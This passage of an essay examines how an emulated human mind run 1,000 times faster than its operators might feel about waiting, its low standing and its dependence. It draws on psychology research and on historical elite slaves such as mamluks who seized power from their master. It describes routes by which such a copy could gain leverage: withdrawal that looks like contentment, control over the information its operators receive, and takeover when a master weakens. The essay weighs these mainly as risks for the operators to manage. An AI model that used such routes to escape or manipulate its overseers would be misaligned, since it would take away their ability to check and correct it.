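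Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. In most of the experiments, they rated their mood after rating how fast their thoughts felt. Pronin and Jacobs had found separately that people take fast thinking as a sign of a good mood. A student who had just reported racing thoughts might have reported feeling good partly because the two seemed to go together.

### A larger test of paced reading

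*The Impact of Thought Speed and Variability on Psychological State* (Rosser and Wright, 2016) used the same reading speeds in an online study with neutral statements. Rosser and Wright began with 603 people and analysed the 263 who completed everything within set time limits.

Fast readers scored higher than slow readers on activation (12.6 against 10.0), which includes feeling impulsive, and their scores were higher than before the task. They were also in a better mood (61 out of 100 against 57). But the fast readers' mood had not improved significantly, while the slow readers' had got worse. So the evidence that speed makes people feel energetic is better than the evidence that it makes them happy. Rosser and Wright didn't measure how powerful people felt.

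The effect on mood may depend on how people feel beforehand. *Thought Acceleration Boosts Positive Mood* (Pronin, Friedman-Wheeler and Yang, 2014) found that fast reading improved the mood of people with mild to moderate symptoms of depression. Rosser and Wright note that the improvement was not significant in people with few or no symptoms.

In Rosser and Wright's study, people's sense of how fast they were thinking had returned to its starting level by the end of the session. Even if a fast mind felt a rush of speed, it might soon get used to it.

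### Why a faster brain might not feel fast

In the reading experiments, people's thoughts sped up but the rest of them did not. A student reading at twice her normal speed still has an ordinary sense of time and remembers how reading usually feels. Roughly, she notices a ratio:

felt speed of thought = current pace ÷ usual pace

The ratio is about 2 for her and 1 for the copy. The copy's thoughts run 1,000 times faster by the operators' clock, but so do the brain processes it uses to judge how long a thought takes, so by its own sense of time it is thinking at its usual pace.

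If the copy lived in a simulated room that ran as fast as it did, with no view of the outside, it couldn't tell whether it was running at 1,000 times human speed or at a thousandth of it. If it could see out when the operators turned up its speed, the people outside would seem to stop moving, but its own thoughts would feel no faster.

So the reading experiments provide almost no evidence about a copy that the company has sped up evenly. But if the company sped up the copy unevenly, for example by doubling only the speed at which it recalls memories, ideas might seem to rush in, and the copy might become cheerful and reckless like the fast readers.

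Pronin's explanation also makes such a response unlikely in the evenly sped-up copy. According to *When the Mind Races*, the experience of thinking fast signals a need to act. *Consequences of Thought Speed* (2018) suggests that people respond to accelerated thinking in ways that help them deal with urgent and rapidly changing situations, but the copy sees hardly anything changing around it.

One could object that the copy would still know it was fast. In the experiment with the tape, students who could reuse other people's ideas may have thought more slowly than those who had to invent new ones, but they felt faster and were in a better mood. The impression of speed seemed to be enough to improve their mood, and a copy that often compared itself with its operators might get a similar impression.

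But those students felt that ideas were coming to them quickly, which is different from knowing a figure for one's speed. An airline passenger can know that she is travelling at 900 km an hour without feeling that she is moving fast, and she may well be bored.

When dealing with the operators, the copy would be more like the slow readers. An operator typing five characters a second produces one every 200 milliseconds, a little slower than the slow version of the college story. If the copy watched the message appear, the wait for each letter would feel like more than three minutes. Slow reading lowered people's mood in both Pronin's experiment and Rosser and Wright's.

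### A conversation at 1,000 times human speed

Suppose the copy asks an operator whether it may delete some old customer files. The operator reads the question, thinks about it for a minute and types a reply.

| What the operator does | Time outside | Time for the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the question | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Thinks | 1 minute | 16.7 hours |
| Types the answer | 30 seconds | 8.3 hours |
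| Total | 1 minute 40 seconds | 27.8 hours |

The copy could then spend an hour writing its next message while the operator waited less than four seconds. Ten exchanges like this would take about 17 minutes for the operator and 12 days for the copy. For the copy, what feels to the operator like a chat would be more like writing letters to someone who answers by the next day's post.

Such a delay might make the copy feel like someone with a slow gardener or like someone waiting in an official's outer office for a permit. The two differ in what they can do about the wait. The employer can complain, hire another gardener or do without one. The applicant can't go in until the official calls her, and if she leaves, she doesn't get the permit.

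A copy asking for permission to delete files is like someone kept waiting in an employer's outer office. It would be closer to the employer's position if the bank's payment system had failed, only the copy could repair it, and an operator was hurrying to fetch the records it had asked for. It might wait just as long for the records as for the permission, but the operator would be assisting it rather than deciding whether it could act. The copy's speed is the same in both cases, so the pause itself doesn't determine whether it feels like the employer or the person kept waiting.

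### Who makes whom wait

The sociologist Barry Schwartz argued in 1974 that powerful people make others wait. Patients wait for doctors, and job applicants wait for managers. The volunteer would have learned this long before the company copied him, so the copy might take its constant waiting as a sign of low rank. If the rank view is right that people respond to such signs, the copy's speed could make it feel less powerful.

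However, powerful people often wait too. A king may wait months for a ship to return, and the head of a company may wait years for a new factory. Neither feels slighted, because nobody is keeping them waiting on purpose. The copy could see an operator's one-minute pause the same way, since a person can't think much faster. The copy would find it harder to excuse an operator who read its question and then took an hour for lunch, which it would experience as six weeks.

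Research on power and time has mostly examined how power affects people's sense of time. Pacific Standard's *Time Waits for No Man* describes a 2014 paper by Moon and Chen in which people assigned to be bosses felt they had more time than those assigned to be employees. In an online study of 103 American adults, those led to see themselves as powerful also reported more control over their time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful People Think They Can Control Time*, people with more power also reported less stress, and people with equal power fell between the two extremes. Moon and Chen concluded that powerful people feel in control of time even when they aren't.

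The copy would have more time than any boss, but these experiments don't show that having a lot of time makes people feel powerful. Prisoners and many unemployed people have plenty of time too. Moon and Chen's explanation depends on control over time, which the copy would have only intermittently. One of their statements was about struggling to keep a schedule because other people interrupt. An operator who interrupted every ten minutes would disturb the copy only about once a week by its own clock, so it might feel free most of the time. It would feel much less free whenever it had to wait for an answer before continuing.

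### How delay might affect the copy's view of its operators

Even if waiting didn't make the copy feel powerful, it might make the copy think less of the people it waited for. In *The Psychology of Waiting Lines*, Maister (1985) quotes a Federal Express advertisement that called waiting frustrating and demoralizing, and he thinks few customers would disagree. But a customer who hates waiting doesn't necessarily think less of the cashier.

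The evidence on how people regard someone who is slow is mostly indirect. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, studied how the speed of a decision affects judgements of the person making it. According to the summary in *Replication of Study 'How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character'* (Han, 2024), people who decided slowly were judged less favourably for doing the right thing, and less harshly for doing the wrong thing, than people who decided quickly.

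To the copy, every human decision would look slow. If it asked an operator not to erase its memories and he agreed after five seconds, the wait would feel like nearly an hour and a half. The copy might think he had been reluctant and give him little credit for agreeing. It might also be less angry with an operator who refused, because he would seem to have agonised over it. All the operators might therefore seem neither very kind nor very cruel.

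The copy could correct for this, because it would know that the operator takes just as long to say good morning. It would need to compare each delay with that person's usual response time. A five-second pause from someone who usually answers in two seconds might be real hesitation.

How badly people take a delay may also depend on how powerful they already feel, much as mothers' reactions to an unresponsive child did in Bugental's experiment. *When Time Has a Will of Its Own* (May and Monga, 2014) found that thinking of time as having a will reduced patience among people who felt powerless, for example about waiting for standard delivery instead of faster shipping, but not among those who felt powerful.

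So if the copy sent its operators irritable messages, the reason might be that it felt helpless rather than superior to them. The operators could look at what it complained about to help tell which. A copy that felt superior might call them stupid, whereas one that felt helpless might keep asking when they would reply and whether it had done something wrong.

### Doing other work during the wait

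An obvious reply is that the copy could ask its question, work on something else for 16.7 hours and then come back for the answer. People do this with email, and hardly any of them feel stuck waiting.

This works if the copy has enough work that doesn't depend on the operator. If it needed approval after every subjective hour of work, and each approval took a minute outside, it would work for one hour in every 17.7, or less than 6% of the time. Having more projects wouldn't help if they all needed the same operator's approval, because he could still approve only one thing a minute. To keep the copy busy, the company would need either to have each approval cover at least 16.7 subjective hours of work or to have about 17 operators giving approvals at that rate.

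A copy of a mathematician might therefore hardly notice the delays, since one good problem could occupy it for years, but a copy whose job was to talk to customers would notice them constantly. Longer absences would also make it hard to resume the conversation. An operator who took a two-week holiday before answering would be replying to a question the copy had asked decades earlier in its own time.

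Other work also fills the time, but it doesn't necessarily change who depends on whom. Someone who brings a laptop to the official's outer office may get a lot done while she waits, but she still needs the permit. If the copy's most important request is that the company keep it running, having many interesting problems to work on might distract it from the wait without making it feel any safer.

The company could remove the wait altogether by letting the copy pause itself until a reply arrived. To the copy, the answer would seem to arrive immediately. The copy could also slow itself to human speed for a conversation and speed up again afterwards. Either option would give it some control over its own time, which it would lose if an operator paused it without asking.

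## People whose ability exceeds their standing

A person with a doctorate who drives a taxi ranks high in education but much lower in occupation and income. Sociologists call this status inconsistency, and *The Career of Status Crystallization* (Smith, 1996) counted more than 200 research papers that had used the idea. The copy would be an extreme case, since it can outthink its operators but needs their permission to delete a file. If people like the taxi driver tend to become bold and dismissive, superior ability alone might produce the effects of power. If they become angry or stop trying, a fast copy that behaved badly might be reacting to its low position.

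### Lenski's study of Detroit

The idea goes back to Emile Benoit-Smullyan, who suggested in 1944 that people with mismatched ranks feel tension and try to make the ranks match. Burton (1972), in *Status Consistency and Secondary Stratification Characteristics in an Urban Metropolis*, quotes his example of the French middle class before the Revolution, who had grown rich but were kept from political power and high prestige by law and custom.

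Lenski (1954), in *Status Crystallization*, turned this into something researchers could measure. Earlier studies had usually given each person a single overall position in society. Lenski instead ranked a cross-section of people in Detroit separately on income, occupation, education and ethnicity, and put all four ranks on a common percentile scale. Each person then got a consistency score:

consistency = 100 − √(sum of (each rank − the person's average rank)²)

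Someone who ranks the same in education, occupation, income and ethnicity scores 100. Suppose a Black doctor in 1950s Detroit ranked at 95 for education and occupation, 80 for income and, because of white residents' prejudice, only 10 for ethnicity. His ranks average 70, and his score is about 30. A white labourer with the opposite ranks (5, 5, 20 and 90) would also score about 30, because the score measures how much a person's ranks differ, not which ones are high.

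Lenski found that people with low scores were more liberal politically. According to *Social Stratification and Political Behavior* (Doob, 1964), they differed from other people in which party they supported and in their views on price controls, government health insurance and how far government power should extend. In a second article, Lenski reported that they took less part in voluntary organisations, and that those who did join were less likely to say they had joined for companionship. He thought they were avoiding painful encounters.

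Lenski later explained why such encounters might be painful, using a Black doctor and a white labourer as his example. The doctor thinks of himself in terms of his highest rank and expects others to do the same. The labourer gains by treating the doctor according to his lowest rank. Each thinks he is right, so at least one of them is likely to end up frustrated and angry. The copy and an operator could have the same disagreement if the copy thought of itself as the engineer who saved the bank's payment system and the operator thought of it as software.

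However, ethnicity may explain most of the Detroit result. Burton describes a reanalysis by Treiman, who found that inconsistency had statistically significant effects on Lenski's political measures only when ethnicity was one of the ranks. Kenkel repeated the research without ethnicity and found no link with politics. Members of ethnic minorities may have had their own reasons to vote Democratic, regardless of their other ranks.

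Burton himself analysed five Detroit surveys and found similarly weak support for Lenski. Once he took age into account, the effects of inconsistency either vanished or could be explained almost as well in other ways.

Even if the result were solid, wanting the government to control prices is not much like the disinhibition that researchers associate with power. Lenski interpreted support for price controls as a wish to change society, which people are more likely to have if the present arrangement frustrates them.

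### Blalock's identification problem

The sociologist Hubert Blalock pointed out a deeper difficulty in the 1960s. Suppose researchers want to know whether resentment depends on a person's ability (A), their standing (S) and the gap between the two. They might add up the three effects:

resentment = b₁A + b₂S + b₃(A − S) = (b₁ + b₃)A + (b₂ − b₃)S

The right-hand side contains only ability and standing, because the gap is calculated from them. We can estimate the two sums in brackets from the data, but infinitely many combinations of b₁, b₂ and b₃ produce the same sums. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and collecting more data doesn't solve it.

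For example, one researcher might believe that each step of the gap adds 2 points of resentment, and that ability and standing have no effects of their own. Another might believe that the gap is irrelevant, but that each step of ability adds 2 points and each step of standing removes 2. Both would predict 6 points of resentment for a person with an ability of 5 and a standing of 2. Their predictions would also match for everyone else, so no survey can show which of them is right.

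Blalock's own solution was to multiply the ranks instead of subtracting them, because a product, unlike a difference, is not a weighted sum of the ranks. Smith objects that Blalock never explained why a product should represent the experience of being mismatched. In 1972, Jackson and Curtis applied the method to 43 outcomes in 2,064 tests and found little or no sign that inconsistency mattered. At the usual 5% threshold, about 100 of those tests would be expected to come out significant by chance.

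Hope (1975), in *Models of Status Inconsistency and Social Mobility Effects*, argued that Blalock's method had replaced Lenski's theory with a different one. Lenski wanted to compare people at the same overall level, some with matching ranks and some without. Hope therefore used the sum of the ranks for a person's level and the difference for the mismatch:

resentment = a(A + S) + b(A − S)

This equation has only one solution, but only because Hope fixed in advance what counts as a mismatch. If resentment depended on ability alone, rising 2 points with each step, the equation would give a = 1 and b = 1. That result would indicate an effect of mismatch even though standing made no difference. Hope accepted this consequence, and said that no evidence could settle the choice between his version and one that used the original ranks.

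The problem is less serious if a mismatch has an effect beyond the sum of the separate effects of ability and standing. For example, resentment might start to rise only when ability exceeds standing, or the size of the gap might matter regardless of which is higher. Lenski's score measured the size of the gap but not its direction, so it is a poor guide to the copy: it treats a brilliant servant and an unintelligent king alike.

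The same problem would affect the company's experiments. Comparing a fast copy with a slow one would not show whether any resentment came from speed or from the mismatch between speed and standing. The company would need four copies of the volunteer, one for each combination of fast or slow speed and high or low standing. Suppose the slow copy with high standing scored 1 for resentment, low standing alone added 2 points, and speed alone added 1. If the effects added up, the fast copy with low standing would score 4. If it scored 7, the other 3 points would come from the combination.

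A mismatch may also have no effect on people who don't notice it. Smith cites a 1978 paper by Blocker and Riedesel, which found little or no relationship between the inconsistency researchers calculated and the inconsistency people reported. The copy would almost certainly notice that it was faster than its operators, but it might not think its speed entitled it to anything.

### Power without status

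In *The destructive nature of power without status*, Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) used this kind of four-way comparison to study control and respect. They told 213 undergraduates that each would work in an imaginary consulting firm with a fellow student they would not meet. Some became Idea Producers and read that other students admired the role. The rest became Workers, a role with menial jobs such as checking for typos, and read that other students looked down on it.

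Everyone then chose what their partner would have to do to qualify for a $50 prize draw. Students with high power could do this without any risk to themselves, but the partners of those with low power could remove them from the draw in return.

The list had ten tasks, and students had to choose at least one. Another group of students had already rated five of the tasks as demeaning, including barking like a dog and saying "I am filthy" five times. The other five were milder, such as telling a joke or clapping 50 times.

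Workers with high power chose 1.12 demeaning tasks on average, while Idea Producers with high power chose 0.67. Among students with low power, the role made no significant difference. Students with both power and status were no more demeaning than those without power, so power seems to have made students more demeaning only when they also lacked respect.

Fast and colleagues suggest that people resent being looked down on, and that power frees them to act on that resentment. This fits Sabey's comparison of power with caffeine. It also fits the version of the rank view in which impunity matters more than rank, because students in all four groups could humiliate their partner, but only those with high power were safe from retaliation.

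The evidence is not very strong, though. If the roles had made no difference to powerful students, a gap this large would still turn up about 3% of the time. Telling students that everyone looks down on Workers may also have hinted to them how a powerful Worker was supposed to behave.

*When the Bases of Social Hierarchy Collide* (2016), a later paper by Anicich and the same three researchers, reported five studies that extended the idea to conflict at work. Employees whose jobs gave them power without status had more conflict with their colleagues. The researchers describe a vicious circle in which people who feel disrespected treat others badly and then get even less respect. Some of this evidence came from real workplaces, which suggests that the effect is not limited to students choosing silly tasks. But jobs that combine power with low status, such as enforcing parking rules, may involve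 more disputes no matter who does them.

Both papers are about people who have control but lack respect. The copy begins with little control, and its operators might admire it or treat it as equipment. Even if it resented its operators, it would be more like the low-power Workers, who had reason to fear retaliation and were no more demeaning than anyone else.

The danger would come if the copy gained control while its operators still treated it as equipment. It could resent this treatment even if it were brilliant. Fast and colleagues point out that a clerk who processes expense claims may be highly capable but get little respect because people look down on the job. They suggest that showing such people respect might make them kinder. If so, the company should make sure its staff treat the copy politely long before they depend on it.

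### Workers who feel overqualified

An overqualified worker is closer to the copy's starting position, with more ability than the job needs but no extra control. Researchers usually study perceived overqualification, a person's belief that their skills, education or experience exceed what their job requires. Up to a third of the world's workers may feel overqualified, according to *Capable Fish or Deficient Ponds?* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

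Burton describes earlier work on status inconsistency theory by Geschwender, who expected people with a good education but a poor job to feel under-rewarded and angry, and people with the opposite mismatch to feel guilty. He thought the angry ones would first try to move up. If they were too old for that, they might turn to prejudice, and if that didn't help, to an extremist movement.

Overqualified workers tend to be angry. *The relationship between perceived overqualification and individual performance and mediating mechanisms* (Yang and Li, 2021), the largest meta-analysis on the subject, combined 383 studies with 575,061 people. Those who felt more overqualified were angrier, more bored, and more likely to leave their jobs and to engage in counterproductive work behaviour (deliberately harming the organisation or the people in it). CU Times (2017), reporting on an earlier meta-analysis,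 gives the examples of arriving late, leaving early, stealing and bullying colleagues. That earlier analysis suggested that such workers felt deprived of a job they had good reason to expect.

Overqualified workers who steal or bully seem to be reacting to what they lack, though their behavior looks like disinhibition. If spare ability made people feel powerful, overqualified workers should on average feel more confident than others, but Yang and Li found no significant link between feeling overqualified and either self-esteem or self-efficacy.

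An average of zero can still hide two opposite effects. In a further analysis, Yang and Li found signs that feeling overqualified raises some people's opinion of themselves, which makes them work better and break fewer rules, but makes others angry, which makes them work worse and break more rules. Liao and colleagues explain the split by three kinds of motivation, which are having a reason to do the job, feeling like doing it, and feeling able to do it. Their meta-analysis of 251 samples supported the prediction that feeling overqualified weakens the first two and strengthens the third. A copy that corrected spelling all day might likewise be certain that it could do the work but see very little point in it.

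*A Meta-Analysis of Perceived Overqualification* (Ge and Sekiguchi, 2026) came closest to finding something like the effects of power. Across 257 samples with 89,617 people, those who felt more overqualified took more initiative, behaved more counterproductively and helped others less. Many people would expect roughly the same of a boss, although these workers had gained no control over anyone.

The three changes did not have the same source, so they are not clear evidence that feeling capable is enough. Ge and Sekiguchi trace the initiative to a feeling of having plenty of personal resources, such as confidence, and the bad behaviour to a feeling that the workplace gave too little. Feeling rich in personal resources was also linked to more helping and less rule-breaking. So the part of the experience most like superior ability seems to have made people bolder and somewhat nicer, much like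 those who felt high personal power in Kim and May's research.

These results are correlations, and they depend on how people see themselves. People can feel overqualified without having more qualifications than the job requires. A narcissist may feel overqualified for a job that he does badly, and an angry person may look for reasons to think the job is beneath her. *Antecedents and consequences of perceived overqualification* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that researchers haven't settled whether the feeling is mainly a liability or a resource, and recommends studies that follow people for longer.

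Yang and Li found a weaker link between feeling overqualified and negative emotions in more collectivist cultures, where people put more weight on their group. Two copies with the same speed and the same dull job might therefore react differently if the volunteers had grown up in different countries.

### Anger, withdrawal and autonomy

An angry worker can break the rules or do less work. *Perceived overqualification, counterproductive work behaviors and withdrawal* (2024) calls these responses fight and flight, and treats both as possible results of the same anger, which some people express and others hold in.

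A copy whose operators could inspect its work and switch it off would have good reason to withdraw. It might answer exactly what they asked and volunteer nothing else. At 1,000 times human speed, it could be idle most of the time and still finish its work sooner than they expected. The operators could easily mistake its withdrawal for contentment.

Giving overqualified people more say in their work seems to help. In Erdogan and Bauer's 2009 study of 244 sales assistants in a Turkish chain of shops, those who felt overqualified tended to be less satisfied with their jobs and more likely to leave, but these links were weaker among assistants who felt empowered. Empowerment included freedom to decide how to do the work, a sense that the work was meaningful, and a sense of having some influence, so we can't tell from the study how much of the benefit came from autonomy alone.

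The company could give the copy a good deal of autonomy without giving it control over anybody. It could let the copy decide how and in what order to do its tasks, and leave it long stretches for its own projects. The company might also use this to test why the copy was rude. If the job had wasted its ability and that was the cause, the copy should become more polite when the work improved. Interesting work alone should make less difference if the copy was rude because being so much faster had made it feel superior.

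### Very able children under adult authority

The copy's relationship with its operators is more like a very able child's relationship with adults than a worker's with a manager. A worker usually takes orders from somebody of roughly similar ability, but a very able child may have to obey adults whose reasoning she can already see is wrong.

The psychologist Leta Hollingworth spent more than 20 years looking for children in and around New York who scored above 180 on an intelligence test. At the time, the score was a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a six-year-old who did as well as an average 11-year-old would score about 183. She found 12 children, and her book about them, *Children Above 180 IQ*, came out in 1942, after her death.

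Hollingworth thought that many of the difficulties of highly intelligent children came from having an adult's intelligence with a child's emotions and a child's place in the world. She noticed that they could develop a negative attitude to authority when the adults in charge of them were illogical or unfair. In bad cases, she thought, such a child might become argumentative and stubborn in any relationship that required obedience. Others withdrew and played alone because children their own age didn't understand their games. She believed that highly intelligent children had to learn to be patient with people who thought less quickly, and that many able adults never learned this.

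This is the human evidence most like the copy's situation, and it doesn't suggest that a large advantage in ability makes people feel like rulers. The children Hollingworth worried about seem to have felt thwarted or lonely. But she studied only 12 children and had no comparison group of ordinary children. The children who came to her attention may also have been unusual in other ways, such as having ambitious parents or being in trouble at school.

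By contrast, Lewis Terman's study of about 1,500 Californian children with high but mostly less extreme scores found that they were, on average, at least as well adjusted as other children. However, Terman relied heavily on teachers to nominate children for testing, and teachers might well have overlooked clever children who often argued.

Later research has looked more at schooling and friendship than at obedience. The Australian researcher Miraca Gross followed 60 young people with IQ scores of 160 or more for about 20 years. Those who had skipped two or more years of school mostly reported satisfying lives and good relationships. Those who had skipped one year or none were less satisfied, and many had trouble making friends. Schools didn't choose at random which children to move up, so the children who skipped more years may already have been easier to get on with. Still, the results suggest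 that much of the trouble comes from the class an able child is placed in.

The copy couldn't skip a year to find its equals, unless the company ran copies of other people at the same speed. It also couldn't look forward to growing up. A bright ten-year-old who has to obey a foolish teacher knows it will be over by summer, but for the copy, summer would be centuries away.

### When a mismatch does harm

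Resentment seems most likely when people think their ability entitles them to something and can see who is withholding it. The overqualified worker blames the employer, and the Black doctor in Lenski's example has good reason to blame the labourer. If such people have little control, their resentment may show only as sulking or minor rule-breaking. It becomes more dangerous when they gain control over others but not respect, as in the experiment by Fast and colleagues.

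People are more likely to withdraw when they can neither improve their position nor safely complain about it. There is less evidence for this, and most of it comes from Lenski's second article, the few children Hollingworth studied, and workers who quit. Quitting is also a mild form of withdrawal that depends on having somewhere else to go. The copy has nowhere else to go, and neither did the enslaved officials and soldiers of some past empires.

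Many mismatches do little harm. Hope notes that leading in one situation and following in another may just be a division of labour. A professor of physics will usually take orders from a driving instructor without feeling insulted, because the instructor knows more about driving and the lesson ends after an hour. The copy might accept its operators' decisions in the same way if they kept to matters they understood better, such as what the bank's customers wanted. It would find this harder if they overruled it on the code.

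## Highly capable people under other people's command

Some slaves have run the finances of an empire or commanded its soldiers. *Slavery and Social Death* (Patterson, 2017), sociologist Orlando Patterson's worldwide comparison of slavery, first published in 1982, treats these elite slaves as the hardest test of his definition of slavery. Their position is also the closest in history to the copy's, because their masters needed their skills and could have them killed.

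### Patterson's account of elite slaves

By Patterson's definition, slaves are powerless against their master, who can back his orders with violence. They are also natally alienated, meaning society recognises no claims between them and their parents, ancestors or children. And they have no honour of their own, however much their master favours them.

Patterson's explanation of why elite slaves don't look powerless is close to Emerson's point that power is always power over somebody. A slave who acted for an emperor could terrify the rest of Rome and still have no defence against the emperor himself. He might influence his master, but that influence depended on one man's trust and could vanish if that man changed his mind or died.

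Rulers often preferred slaves and freedmen (former slaves) for their most trusted jobs. In the eighth century, a relative complained to the caliph al-Mahdi that he favoured freedmen. The caliph replied that he could seat a freedman beside him in public, so close that their knees touched, and then send the same man to groom his horse without offending him. A free supporter, he said, would refuse and bring up his family's services to the dynasty. This is good evidence of what the caliph wanted, but not of whether the freedmen minded.

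Patterson may make slaves sound more isolated than they were. Brown (2009) argues that historians have followed him too readily, and points to a funeral aboard the slave ship Hudibras where captives formed new ties. Elite slaves also formed ties, often with colleagues they had trained or served with.

### The Roman emperors' secretaries

Under the emperor Claudius, who ruled from 41 to 54, the freedmen Narcissus, Pallas and Callistus ran the offices that handled his letters, his finances and the petitions people sent him. Freedmen couldn't hold army posts, but the finance office paid for the army and navy, the grain supply and public works.

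Patterson thinks Rome used slaves partly because it suddenly needed many skilled administrators, and people with those skills were usually content to stay where they were. Enslavement forced them to move. Upper-class Romans also thought secretarial work was beneath them. And because a slave had no separate legal identity, he could handle his master's money directly in a way a free agent couldn't.

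The emperor could have any of these men tortured to death, and Augustus sometimes did. They were in even more danger when the emperor who protected them died. Agrippina, the mother of the new emperor Nero, got rid of Narcissus as soon as Claudius was dead.

Most imperial slaves and freedmen seem to have done their jobs well, but some used their positions for their own ends. Chamberlains, who looked after the emperor's rooms, sold anxious senators daily reports of his mood, some of which they made up. When Nero toured Greece, he left the freedman Helius in charge of Rome, and Helius had the nobleman Sulpicius Camerinus killed.

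Patterson quotes the historian A. M. Duff on the freedmen who worked as deputies to heads of department. Under an honest and watchful head, a deputy made only his salary. Under a careless one, he could run a large illegal trade. If the head was dishonest, the deputy would eventually learn the head's secrets and charge him for silence.

### The soldiers who took Egypt in 1250

Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought large numbers of young Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea and had them trained as cavalry. People called such soldiers mamluks, from an Arabic word for "owned". They converted to Islam and normally gained their freedom after training, but remained bound to the master who had bought them. He controlled their pay and promotion, and could imprison or kill them.

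The sultan died in 1249, while a French army was invading Egypt. His mamluks helped defeat the invaders early the next year. The sultan's son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne and began giving important posts to his own followers. In May 1250 the mamluks killed him, and within months one of their commanders, Aybak, was sultan.

The historian Daniel Pipes, whom Patterson quotes, explains how this could happen, and his explanation fits Emerson's account of dependence. A ruler who trusts his slave soldiers gives them more power. As their power grows, they need him less and become less loyal. He never chooses to give up control, but by then they can take it from him by force.

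But loyalty didn't always fail when the master grew weak. When a governor called al-Muhallabi faced certain defeat, he told his freedmen to save themselves. They answered that he had freed them and made them rich, and they fought beside him until they were all dead.

Egypt's new rulers kept the system that had enslaved them, and went on buying boys and training them as soldiers. According to Patterson, they also insisted that only slaves could succeed them, but this was not always true of the throne, which descendants of the mamluk sultan Qalawun held for most of a century.

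### Palace eunuchs in Ming China

By one estimate that Patterson cites, China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644) had more than 100,000 eunuchs (castrated men) at the height of their power, 70,000 of them in the capital. Patterson counts them as slaves, though some had themselves castrated to get palace work. Most did ordinary jobs, but a few handled the emperor's paperwork, ran his secret police or commanded troops.

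Zheng He was one of the most capable people to serve under someone else's command. Ming soldiers captured him as a boy, and he grew up in the service of a prince who later became emperor. Between 1405 and 1433 he led seven expeditions across the Indian Ocean, some with more than 20,000 men. He had as good a chance as anyone to become an independent ruler. But when he captured a king in Sri Lanka, he brought the king back to the emperor, and he kept returning to China for new orders.

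Wei Zhongxian had much less obvious talent. According to the dynasty's official history, he couldn't read. But he had the trust of a young emperor who took little interest in government, and in the 1620s he used the secret police to have his critics tortured and killed. Officials around the country built temples in his honour while he was still alive. The emperor died in 1627, and his successor dismissed Wei, who hanged himself.

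Eunuchs under the earlier Tang dynasty commanded the palace armies, so they did not have to rely on an emperor's favour. Patterson reports that they put seven of the last nine Tang emperors on the throne and murdered the other two. Ming eunuchs also held some military posts, but they never gained that kind of control over the succession.

Servants who were not enslaved, castrated or armed could also gain influence through access to a ruler. In Tudor England, a nobleman or gentleman called the Groom of the Stool attended the king at the toilet. He controlled who could see the king, which made him one of the most influential people at court.

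### Whether their conduct followed their ability or their control

The mamluks could already ride and shoot when they obeyed al-Salih. The main change by May 1250 was that their master was dead and they were the strongest force in the country. Duff's deputies were equally skilled under careless and strict heads, but took bribes only when they could get away with it. If Wei really couldn't read, unusual ability probably doesn't explain how he behaved.

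This fits the control view, but it is weaker evidence than it might seem. Control gives people opportunities whether or not it changes how they think, since nobody can sell news of the emperor's mood without access to the emperor. The dictator games with more payout options had the same problem. Also, the chronicles probably leave out brilliant slaves who grew arrogant without gaining any control, because they would have been beaten and no chronicler would have heard of them.

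It would help to know how these people behaved after losing control, but few lived long enough. One who did was Pallas, whom Nero dismissed in 55. Later that year, accusers named some of Pallas's freedmen as his partners in a plot. According to the Roman historian Tacitus, Pallas replied that at home he gave his servants orders only with a nod or a wave of the hand, or in writing if the orders needed explaining, so that he never had to speak to them. If this is true, he was still haughty after losing his office. But he was also still extremely rich and the master of a large household, so he still had control over other people, though no longer over the state's money.

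Zheng He is a problem for any simple version of the control view, since he commanded ships and soldiers far from his master for years at a time. He may have stayed loyal out of gratitude or habit, or because his men's families and his own future were in China. The approach-inhibition theory allows for such cases because it predicts that being accountable to someone restrains the effects of power.

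Contempt may also have affected how elite slaves behaved. Patterson thinks Roman aristocrats despised a freedman more the richer and more powerful he became. In the experiment by Fast, Halevy and Galinsky, students with power but no respect humiliated their partners most, and some freedmen may have been cruel for the same reason.

Ability and high office didn't make everyone immune to insults. Ibrahim Pasha was grand vizier of the Ottoman Empire from 1523 to 1536, second only to the sultan. When he offered to testify in a case, a judge refused to hear him because he was still legally a slave. Ibrahim went to the sultan in tears. The sultan said the judge was right in law, and could only offer to free him. The judge then drew up the document freeing Ibrahim and presented it to him in front of the leading men of the court. His high office seems to have made being a slave hurt more, as with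 other kinds of status inconsistency.

### Hostile chroniclers and missing voices

Most of these stories come from people with reasons to distort them. Tacitus was a senator, and senators resented taking orders from former slaves. The best-known portrait of a rich freedman is Trimalchio, a character in a satirical novel by Petronius. In China, the scholars who compiled the official history came from a class that had competed with eunuchs for the emperor's attention. Chroniclers under mamluk rule had reason to flatter the mamluks, because they needed to stay on good terms with them.

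The master may also have been responsible for some of the conduct. Suetonius, a Roman biographer, wrote that the emperor Vespasian gave provincial posts to his greediest freedmen so that he could later execute them and take their money. Taisuke Mitamura, a historian of Chinese eunuchs, noted that people blamed the eunuch and regarded the emperor as blameless. A copy that sent customers threatening letters might likewise be following its operators' instructions.

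Chroniclers also remembered the worst cases, while eunuchs who did routine work honestly, such as keeping the palace's firewood accounts, are mostly forgotten. If only one in a thousand of the Ming eunuchs had abused his position, chroniclers would still have had about 100 cases to record.

Hardly any elite slaves left a record of what power felt like. Helius may have enjoyed having a nobleman killed, or he may have been terrified of what Nero would do if a rival survived. Psychologists would call only the enjoyment a power effect, and we can't tell from the chronicles which he felt.

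### A mind that its owners can pause, copy or erase

The copy would share the elite slave's dependence. It can't leave, it has no legal standing or family that the company must respect, and its owners keep it because it is good at something. Its influence over them could also grow in the same way. Patterson wrote of such masters that "isolation is vulnerability; the control of communication is power." Operators who understood the bank's systems only through the copy's summaries would be like an emperor who heard about his empire only from his chamberlain. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the operators couldn't check everything the copy produced.

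The company could reduce the risk by keeping another source of information, such as engineers who test the code themselves. It should also be careful about changes of management. Turanshah wrongly assumed that the soldiers he inherited from his father would be loyal to him, and a new owner might make the same mistake with the copy.

Punishment would work differently for the copy, which has no body to whip unless the company simulates one. A Roman emperor who executed a secretary lost the man's skills, but the company could erase a copy that refused to work and start that morning's backup, which would have nearly the same skills. The backup would not remember refusing, so it would learn nothing from the punishment.

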